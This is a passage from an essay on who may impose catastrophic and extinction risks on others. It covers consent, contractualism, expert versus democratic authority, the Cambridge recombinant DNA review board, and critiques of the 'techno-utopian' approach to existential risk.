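A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough to justify imposing a risk without consent, because that would let a factory's owners endanger its neighbours for profit. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person exposed is too strict. Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive around Stockholm, so under that requirement he could stop them. But drivers exchange similar risks, and each gains from a rule that lets everyone drive. People can also exchange different risks. If the neighbours of each of two factories use only the other factory's products, both groups may be better off with both factories.

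Hansson adds a fairness requirement. Without it, a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only marginally better off than they would be outside society. His final criterion permits exposing someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person gains. This requires a developer to justify exposing each person, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires showing only that the total benefits exceed the total risks.

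Suppose the example technology adds $300 billion a year to the American economy, or about $880 per American, and nothing anywhere else. A farmer in Malawi bears the same one-in-a-million chance of death as an American but gets no benefit. She doesn't impose any comparable risk on Americans either, so there is no exchange, and the technology seems to fail the test.

Its defenders could answer that the farmer benefits from a larger system of risky technologies, which has given her vaccines, fertiliser and a mobile phone. Hansson, who calls his criterion preliminary, doesn't specify where one system ends and another begins. If the system is modern technology as a whole, a dangerous and useless machine could meet the criterion because penicillin is part of the same system. But if every technology must benefit everyone it endangers, the two factories fail as well, and so does most of industry.

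Under the fairness requirement, however the system's boundaries are drawn, the farmer can object that a few rich countries run nearly all the activities that could kill everyone and keep most of the gains. The Americans could meet part of this objection by sharing the gains. At the earlier price of $10 per person, paying everyone in the world would take $80 billion of the $300 billion a year.

That sum is surprisingly affordable, but the price comes from studies of workers who risked their own deaths, not everyone's. Money also doesn't remove a difference between this technology and driving. Hansson points out that averages are a good guide to road accidents because there are so many, but a nuclear war can't be averaged out. A system that includes a chance of extinction might end before it has repaid anyone.

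### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists also start from the individual. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right if it follows principles that nobody can reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for reasons of their own, such as the burden it would put on them, and nobody may add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. A contractualist would therefore save one woman's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

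What counts as a person's complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects at the time of the decision, rather than ex post, by how people actually end up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

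Judged ex post, the second vaccine is worse, because some child will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg. Frick asks what a guardian would choose for one child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to the child and the second 9.99. The same holds for every child, so Frick chooses the second. Officials could later tell even the parents of children who died that the choice was best for each child, given what officials knew at the time. Scanlon had favoured the ex post view but changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper.

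Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. A bystander must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view lets the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable, and recommends an amended ex post view instead.

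The example technology shows a different weakness in the ex ante view. Each person's complaint is only a millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and the view does not add the 8 billion complaints together. Suppose the technology would save one child a year who would otherwise certainly die. That child's complaint against a ban is far stronger than anyone's complaint against the technology, so someone who looked only at the strongest complaint would accept 8,000 expected deaths a year to save one child a year.

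The ex post view gives no clear answer, because in almost every year the technology kills nobody. Zameska, another philosopher who writes on contractualism, interprets the view as counting the full value of an outcome regardless of its probability. That makes the technology unacceptable, but it also rules out making toast, which might kill someone too. If contractualists instead discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, that chance is again one in a million, because either everyone dies or nobody does. The two views give different answers about vaccines because the children's risks are independent, which is not the case with extinction.

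These results support a broader criticism in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015), which argues that many contractualist principles turn out to be aggregation under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Contractualists could consider the number of people affected alongside individual complaints, which seems sensible for a risk to 8 billion people. But then someone has to decide how much weight that number gets, and reasonable people will disagree.

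### Asking for consent

Being able to justify a risk to people is also different from having their agreement. One suggestion is that people tacitly agree to a risk by continuing to live in a society that runs it. David Hume rejected a similar argument about consent to government in 1748. He wrote that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Nobody can opt out of the example technology either, so remaining in the society is not evidence of consent.

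Another suggestion is that people would agree to the risk under fair conditions, for instance if they didn't know what place they would have in society. Hansson objects that even then they might follow different rules for dealing with risk. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome when choosing society's basic principles, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected well-being. Applied to the example technology, Rawls's rule would lead them to refuse, unless refusing could also end in extinction. Harsanyi's would lead them to accept if the benefits were large enough. Whichever rule is used, the real people who bear the risk would still not have agreed to it.

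The remaining option is to ask everyone, but requiring them all to agree gives each person a veto. Hansson could stop his neighbours from driving and they could stop him from heating his house with coal, resulting in what he calls "a society of stalemates". Even if 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people agreed, 800,000 would not. Some of those people might have no real objection and be holding out for money. Small children and people not yet born are among those who couldn't answer at all.

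A veto can also lead to deaths. Suppose the example technology would prevent 100,000 deaths a year from disease. After subtracting its 8,000 expected deaths, it would save 92,000 lives a year, and one person could block it. A defender of the veto could point out that the person who blocks it doesn't give anyone the disease. Thomson, for example, holds that nobody has a claim to be saved. But this shows only that the refusal infringes no right of the patients, and the defender must still explain why one person's caution should decide the matter for them.

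The veto is even harder to defend if the technology would protect people from a larger risk of extinction. If the technology removed a three-in-a-million yearly chance of everyone dying from some other cause, blocking it would leave humanity with 24,000 expected deaths a year instead of 8,000, and nobody consented to the larger risk either. A unanimity rule favours whatever happens when people fail to agree, however dangerous that is.

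Individuals' objections should still limit what anyone may do to them. The farmer in Malawi has good grounds to demand that the Americans make the technology safer, share its benefits or abandon it if it offers her nothing. But people will disagree about whether to go ahead, and the technology can't run without also exposing those who reject it. Some collective authority therefore has to make one decision for everyone. Nozick recognised a similar need when he discussed which small risks to allow. Without a state, he wrote, there is no central apparatus "capable of making, or entitled to make, these decisions". No existing body clearly fits that description for risks to the whole world.

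## The argument that the competent should decide

According to an old proposal, if one authority has to decide for everyone, it should be whoever would decide best. The argument has three premises: some decisions have better and worse answers, some people are better than others at finding the better ones, and people whose lives a decision could ruin can demand that whoever makes it is competent.

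The first premise is easy to accept for catastrophic risks, since voters can approve a terrible gamble even in a fair vote. The second is plausible for colliders but much less certain for AI, because forecasters disagree widely about it.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has done most to defend the third. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway, one that relies on a conspiracy theory, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if he is guilty, because of how the jurors reached them. He would still have no such duty if the same jurors had judged every other case well. Brennan derives a "competence principle" from these cases, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects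 significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that come from a body with those faults.

Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, including children and foreign residents. Brennan argues that if most voters choose out of ignorance or prejudice, they expose everyone else to undue risk, much like a doctor who prescribes drugs on arbitrary grounds. He proposes restricting the vote to competent citizens, perhaps through an exam. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he also discusses a milder arrangement in which everyone votes but a council of well-informed citizens can veto laws, though not pass them.

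Brennan's competence principle can also rule out decisions by experts. It disqualifies the incompetent but doesn't imply that the most knowledgeable should rule, and it applies to each decision separately. Arthur Compton had a Nobel Prize in physics, but if he made up his three-in-a-million figure, as Bethe said, a decision based on it would violate the principle.

A society can also make competent decisions more likely without restricting the vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* places more of the burden on political parties. If every party on the ballot has a sound programme, voters can easily choose competently. People choosing between three credible plans for controlling a hazard don't need to understand the physics, though they do need some reason to believe the plans are credible.

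### Why catastrophic risk looks like the strongest case

Voters notice when schools get worse or prices rise, and can vote out the government. They can't do this after extinction, and beforehand a reckless government and a careful one may look the same to them. Experts get no feedback from extinction either, but they have the time and training to study near misses and check each other's calculations.

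Most voters have little incentive to do such work. Suppose a vote has one chance in 60 million of deciding an American presidential election, and one candidate would ban the one-in-a-million technology for four years. A selfish voter gains practically nothing by studying the question, because the ban would remove only a four-in-a-million chance of dying and a single vote is very unlikely to bring it about.

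Brennan thinks that ignorance is rational even for altruists, but this seems wrong for the largest risks. The ban would prevent 32,000 expected deaths worldwide. A 60-millionth of that is about 0.0005 of a life, worth roughly $5,000 at $10 million a life. An altruist who might otherwise vote the wrong way therefore has a good reason to spend a weekend reading about the technology. But hardly anyone thinks about voting this way, so the problem remains in practice.

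People also handle small probabilities badly. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes "probability neglect", in which frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. The surveys on extinction suggest that people don't grasp numbers of victims well either.

Voters seem to undervalue prevention too. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government that prevents a pandemic may get even less credit, because voters never see the pandemic it prevented.

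### Dahl's guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl took the case for expert rule seriously before rejecting it. His lecture *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, defines guardians as a small elite with both the knowledge to see what is good for the public and the virtue to pursue it. Plato and Confucius each proposed something similar, and Lenin claimed such knowledge for his party. Dahl thought nuclear weapons offered the best modern case for guardianship because few subjects are so complex and none could harm so many people.

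His main answer is that nuclear policy depends on moral judgments, on which weapons experts have no special skill. He imagines two strategies. Under the first, nuclear war is unlikely but would kill almost every American. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first and 40 per cent under the second, each strategy would kill about a tenth of the population on average, and no amount of knowledge about missiles will show which is better.

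Experts can also be inconsistent about risk. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first, but switched to the second when the same options were worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

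Dahl then turns to the experts' practical record. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. In 1982 the American centre for warning of a nuclear attack still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. The official who looked after the briefcase containing the president's nuclear codes said that no president he served could open it. If the aide carrying it had been shot on the way, somebody would have had to blow it open.

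A defender of guardianship could reply that these embarrassing failures call for better guardians. The critics of the warheads, for example, may have known a good deal about strategy themselves. Dahl answers that nobody has found a reliable way to choose and train guardians, or remove bad ones. Unchecked power also tempts guardians to serve their own interests, and it tempts their subordinates to tell them what they want to hear. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning.

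Dahl objects to giving unchecked power to rulers whom the public cannot remove. He distinguishes them from officials whose authority a democracy delegates and can take back. His conclusion that technocrats should be governed, rather than govern, still allows powerful expert agencies.

### Insulated agencies under elected control

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, proposed such an agency in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought American risk regulation was stuck in a circle in which an alarmed public pressed Congress to act, Congress passed rigid laws, and agencies working with uncertain science produced inconsistent rules that did little to restore public confidence.

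One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, the site was safe enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Spending another $9.3 million would raise this to 245 days, though the site was a swamp, so no children were eating the soil.

Breyer wanted a small group of career civil servants, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, to compare hazards across government and shift money towards the worst ones. The group would have prestige and some protection from day-to-day politics, but Congress could still change its powers. It might have moved the $9.3 million from the swamp to monitoring for new pathogens. Breyer's proposal answers the worry about voters' incentives without taking away anyone's vote.

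Sunstein also wants politically insulated experts to make more of these decisions, using cost-benefit analysis. He argues that governments should respond to citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes. In *Misfearing* (2006), he stresses that people both fear things that are nearly harmless and neglect serious dangers. Neglect may be the more important mistake for a civilization-scale risk.

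In *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object that values and mistakes are hard to separate. They argue that people tend to see as dangerous whatever threatens their idea of a good society. Someone who prizes free markets, for example, may doubt an environmental danger partly because accepting it would justify regulation. The same tendency affects experts' judgments. If so, using cost-benefit analysis to dismiss public fears as errors may also dismiss a view about how people should live. Kahan and colleagues concede that this dismissal could be the best argument for Sunstein's agencies, since it would keep some bitter cultural conflicts out of the law.

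Sunstein replied that such cultural differences themselves result from limited rationality, partly because people pick up fears from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular views of risk in this way.

Both sides have a point about different parts of the decision. Culture has no bearing on whether a collider can make dangerous strange matter, and an agency should correct a public that gets this wrong. How much danger to accept for cheaper electricity is a question of values, and cost-benefit analysis relies on a price per death that many people would reject.

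A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that better reasoning would settle such disputes. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the experiment to this argument with Sunstein. Kahan and three colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't. More users than non-users got better, but the rate was lower among users, at 75 per cent against 84 per cent. People who were good with numbers usually noticed this. But when the same figures were said to describe cities that had banned concealed handguns, these people did much better if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate were also the most divided. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. If it holds up, Sunstein's agencies would need members with varied politics as well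 as technical training. AI may be an easier case for now, since most Democrats and most Republicans think it is developing too quickly.

### Whether crowds can outdo experts

A body of ordinary voters can be much wiser than its members, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed this in 1785. The table gives the chance that the majority is right when people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right.

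| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, about 551 vote correctly on average, and a majority needs only 501. Chance typically shifts the total by about 16 votes, so it almost never falls below 501. A panel of nine independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time reaches the right majority less often, about 98 per cent of the time. But if voters are each right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

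The result also depends heavily on voters judging independently. If each of the 1,001 voters copies one of five commentators, with about 200 followers apiece, there are only five opinions. If each commentator is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 59 per cent of the time.

A related idea, the "miracle of aggregation", needs only a few informed voters. Suppose that 20,000 people in an electorate of a million know the right answer and the other 980,000 guess at random. The guesses nearly cancel out, and the informed voters decide the result. But if 51.5 per cent of the guessers choose the wrong answer, it wins by more than 9,000 votes. Brennan sets both results aside because most democratic theorists now think they don't apply to real elections.

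Jury theorems are especially hard to apply to unprecedented catastrophes, because nobody can check whether voters are right more than half the time. The same problem affects experts. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb all relied on the same incomplete model, and polling 1,000 more people who used it would not have helped.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a different case for crowds in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a group's intelligence depends on how differently its members think, as well as on their individual ability. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and another remembers marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses.

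Part of her argument draws on an identity from the social scientist Scott Page:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity of the guesses,

where each term is a squared distance. Suppose that a type of laboratory has 10 leaks a decade. Three specialists with the same training guess 12, 13 and 14, for an average of 13 and a squared error of 9. Three laypeople guess 4, 12 and 17. Their average individual error is about 29.7, much worse than the specialists' 9.7, but the diversity of their guesses is about 28.7, which leaves a group error of only 1. Their average is 11.

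The equation is always true, so it can't show that laypeople usually do better. If they had guessed 14, 22 and 27, their guesses would have been just as diverse but their average would have been 21. Landemore also relies on a theorem by Page and the economist Lu Hong that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support such broad claims. The theorem also assumes that group members agree on which of two solutions is better, but people arguing about extinction often don't.

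Landemore argues that including everyone, or choosing people by lot, is safer than the most obvious alternative, a diverse panel of experts, because nobody knows in advance which perspectives a future problem will require. This is a good reason to let outsiders look for dangers that specialists have missed, but a weaker reason to hold a mass vote, because a voter who has spotted a danger can't explain it on a ballot paper. And the two outsiders who found the flaw in the Brookhaven safety argument were a physicist and a philosopher who had thought about such problems for years.

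### The Cambridge board

In the 1970s, scientists and a group of citizens separately considered the hazard of recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that it could create new diseases, and in 1974 they paused the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules.

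Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a rather hurried end to the Asilomar conference. The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement and called the final vote after the lunch bell had rung. Four or five people voted against it, one of whom complained that he hadn't seen the final wording. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH's fuller guidelines of June 1976 ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could contain an organism, and ranked experiments by how much containment they needed.

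Harvard was then planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor and a longtime opponent of the university, held public hearings, and the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium and waited for advice from a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

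The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he rejected a panel of scientists because it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and hadn't already taken sides. He also decided against mixing supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Science for the People counted nine appointees, none of them a research scientist. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, the secretary of a hospital board and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases.

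The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) likens the board to a citizens' court that wanted proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt. In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

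The Cambridge city council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) in February by nine votes to none. The ordinance required all P3 experiments to use specially weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Institutions also had to test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics and monitor whether organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. The ordinance put a city committee in charge of overseeing the research and banned experiments that the NIH considered riskier than P3 experiments.

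The Crimson calls the board's rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, but the board's rules did affect research. The virologist David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH allowed. Still, Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules for P3 laboratories seemed strict enough for P4.

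The board is good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute without panicking, but much weaker evidence about elections. Its members spent about 100 hours on one question and knew that each of their votes mattered, so they had an incentive to learn that ordinary voters lack. Two or three also had medical training, and the board borrowed the rule about weakened organisms from a University of Michigan study. Brennan judges people by how they reach a decision, and by that standard the board may have done better than the scientists at Asilomar.

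The case also doesn't show that citizens can correct a serious expert error. The board's conclusions were close to the NIH's, and scientists later came to think the main hazard was much smaller than they had feared. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told the Crimson that the debate had almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

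The board's task was to protect public health in Cambridge. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had asked during the dispute why anyone would talk only about Cambridge when people came to Harvard from all over. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world".

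## The argument that experts lack the authority to decide

The Cambridge board's advice became law because the city council voted for it. If nine biologists had appointed themselves and announced the same rules, Harvard could have ignored them, however good the rules were. Many democrats think that in government generally, even people who know best have no right to decide for everyone else.

### Expert and boss

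In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that expertise gives someone the authority to decide. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly what a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can be that basis.

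Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three tenets. The truth tenet holds that some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who wins the vote. The knowledge tenet holds that a few people know that standard better than the rest. The authority tenet holds that their knowledge entitles them to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) notes that many democrats reject the truth tenet or the knowledge tenet, arguing that politics is a matter of preference or that everyone knows about equally much. Estlund accepts both tenets. He thinks that without the truth tenet it is hard to make sense of civil rights campaigners, who believe that a properly passed law can still be unjust. The truth tenet is even harder to deny for catastrophic risks, because whether a reactor is safe doesn't depend on a vote.

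Estlund rejects the authority tenet because he thinks nobody has authority over other people without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Crazy and vicious views are not qualified, so a Nazi's objection to equal treatment does not count. But a mistaken view can still be qualified. Estlund argues that a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, even if the pope had direct access to God's will. Similarly, citizens with decent reasons to doubt a panel's wisdom can defeat its claim to rule, even if the panel is in fact wise.

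Estlund argues that the requirement doesn't rule out democracy, even though people also have decent reasons to doubt majority rule, because unequal power needs an extra justification. Someone who loses a vote today may win tomorrow, but someone without a vote is permanently subject to those who have one. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on which views are qualified, and Estlund gives no complete account of that. No government can be justified if almost any view qualifies, but if few do, an epistocrat could try to disqualify anyone who doubts the experts.

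In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund treats John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes as a hard case. Estlund accepts that a better-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely. But an educated minority might also share faults that cancel out the benefit, for instance if most of them are rich white men. Officials could correct for this by choosing a group of graduates that matches the population in race, class and sex. The group might still contain more racists than average, which would be hard to check, or differ in a way nobody had thought of, as in Estlund's imagined case where the highly educated are unusually sexually frustrated and govern like puritans. Objectors need only reasonably suspect such a bias, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, rather than prove it.

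Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend this worry to any procedure that selects voters by their observed competence, since it will often select for other traits too. For example, the extinction specialists in the forecasting tournament were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, so a government that appointed such people for their knowledge would also get their values.

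According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among democratic theorists is that disagreement about who is wise and suspicion of bias make epistocracy unjustifiable. But this view doesn't require everyone to have exactly equal power. Estlund, for example, is not sure he would want to give up the extra power of legislators, judges and appointed officials. His argument therefore counts against experts who claim a right to rule because of what they know, but much less against a nuclear regulator that an elected legislature has set up and can abolish.

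### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano objects to rule by the competent on different grounds. In *The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that a society must treat people as equals in ways they can see. People disagree about justice, and their judgments tend to be biased towards their own interests and experience. An equal say helps correct for other people's biases and publicly affirms that each person counts equally. A council of experts might in fact weigh everyone's interests equally, but the people it ruled would have to trust that it did.

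The argument is strongest when people have roughly equal stakes, as Christiano explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He thinks citizens of a modern state usually do, because so much in their lives depends on the same laws, courts and schools. Extinction would kill everyone, though the benefits of running the risk may go to a few. Christiano would extend his principle beyond national borders only cautiously, and for now mainly through fair negotiation between states.

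Christiano argues that a democratic legislature loses its authority when it clearly violates basic rights or when one group loses almost every vote. Neither limit obviously stops a majority from approving a reckless technology that endangers everyone alike, since a society can treat its members as equals while exposing them all to the same danger. Christiano would still want good evidence before giving the decision to anyone else. He points out that if a majority might abuse a minority, giving power to an even smaller minority is unlikely to be a reliable remedy. His evidence is that strong democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do, but this is weak evidence of how well either handles a very small chance of extinction.

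### Brennan's reply, and the effect of extreme stakes

Jason Brennan, who argues that people have a right to competent decisions, denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that a nutritionist may not force even a beneficial diet on anyone. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet" that incompetent people should not have power over others. He therefore needs to show only that bad voters have no right to rule, not that experts have one.

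This reply is partly right, because nobody has a right to gamble carelessly with other people's lives, but taking authority away from careless voters doesn't give it to anyone else. If nobody had authority over the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, nobody could forbid it, and its owners would probably run it. Brennan also needs a test of incompetence, which people could suspect of bias as easily as a test of wisdom.

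Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy avoid the charge of bias, and that the charge against the others depends on doubtful empirical assumptions. In one of his proposals, everyone votes, provides demographic details and takes a test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if it had been well informed. The count still includes every demographic group. But somebody has to write the test and build the statistical model, and citizens might reasonably distrust whoever does.

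*Authority and Expertise* makes a different case against rule by experts, arguing that people have reason to obey an expert only if doing so is easier or more reliable than judging for themselves. In a society with many outlooks, some citizens have no reason to obey any expert, and others have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everyone. On AI, for example, some would trust the specialists and others the superforecasters.

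It may still seem perverse to insist that experts lack the authority to decide when humanity could go extinct. Suppose that elected governments have a 2 per cent chance of allowing human extinction this century, and that a council of experts would halve that chance. The council would prevent 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. A citizen's doubts about the council's wisdom seem minor by comparison.

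Estlund can't dismiss this, because he values democracy partly for its results. He points out that a coin toss is also fair, but nobody thinks it could justify coercing people. He compares democracy to a jury system, in which a jailer has a duty not to free prisoners he privately believes are innocent, but only because trials tend to reach the right verdict. He similarly expects democracies to do better than chance, especially at avoiding great evils such as war, famine and epidemics. If legislatures did no better than chance at recognising technologies that could kill everyone, his theory would give them little authority over such technologies.

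But the example assumes that everybody knows the council would halve the risk. If the evidence were so strong that no reasonable person could deny this, the council would have a good claim to meet Estlund's requirement, since only unqualified views would reject its authority. High stakes don't make the evidence stronger. Astronomers who had tracked an asteroid on course for Earth would face few reasonable objections to their forecast, but forecasters of extinction from AI face many, including from each other.

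An emergency can also justify an act by someone with no authority. A passenger may grab the steering wheel if the driver falls asleep, and a technician who sees that a collider is about to destroy the Earth may cut the power without waiting for a vote. Neither gains a right to decide how fast everyone drives or which experiments go ahead.

Supporters of democracy may have their own reason to bar ordinary majorities from accepting some risks. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) considers the old question of whether democracy is required even when voters would abolish it. Extinction would also end democracy, so a constitutional limit on extinction risk could protect later voters' power to decide, though it would leave open who should write the limit.

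### The case against the techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the people who study human extinction. Both were insiders, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their 2024 book version makes much the same case.

Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in most of the field's best-known works. It has three pillars:

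- Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human limits, such as vastly longer lives or minds that run on computers.
- Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very long-run future.

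Together, these views can make the present seem almost negligible. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, or 10⁵² people on average. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³² expected lives, compared with the 8 billion people alive now. Someone who acted on this arithmetic alone might sacrifice a billion living people to make extinction very slightly less likely. Cremer and Kemp don't accuse most researchers of wanting this, and they acknowledge that not every work that uses the approach explicitly supports all of it.

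Cremer and Kemp argue that hardly anyone shares this combination of values. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. These surveys are thin evidence of what the world's population thinks, but the conclusion is probably right. Most Americans in the survey by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad, even after being reminded of the long-term consequences. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to relying on a single unpopular view when so much is uncertain.

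Their best argument concerns the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and he counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of peace and equality without major technological progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe, while the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not be if happier successors replaced us.

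Toby Ord defines existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential", and suggests that people should first make the world safe and then work out together what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. The same problem affects Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, but it also depends on which other futures Ord would count as ruined, and knowledge of viruses or AI gives nobody special authority to decide that.

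The definition can also change which policies look safe. To someone who thinks permanent stagnation is a catastrophe, a ban on a dangerous technology may seem almost as bad as the technology. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers too often assume nobody can stop new technologies and therefore recommend developing protective ones first. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it to try to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, but a 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research.

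They first propose separating three questions that researchers tend to mix: how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, and what kind of society people should want. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, and to study what makes societies vulnerable as well as the hazards that might strike them. They argue that the field should recruit people with other values, and that policies to reduce risk should go through citizens' assemblies and wait for approval from a wider public.

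### What survives the replies

One reply is that people don't need exotic values to oppose extinction. Suppose someone wants a population of 8 billion ordinary people to continue on Earth for another 100,000 years, and gives each future life only 1 per cent of the weight of a present one. With lifespans of 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time. Together they would count for as much as 100 billion people today, more than 12 times the present population. Shulman and Thornley argue for precautions without counting future generations at all. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction. Their criticism therefore has little force against work on preventing it, but still applies when researchers classify other futures as existential catastrophes, such as a world without much new technology.

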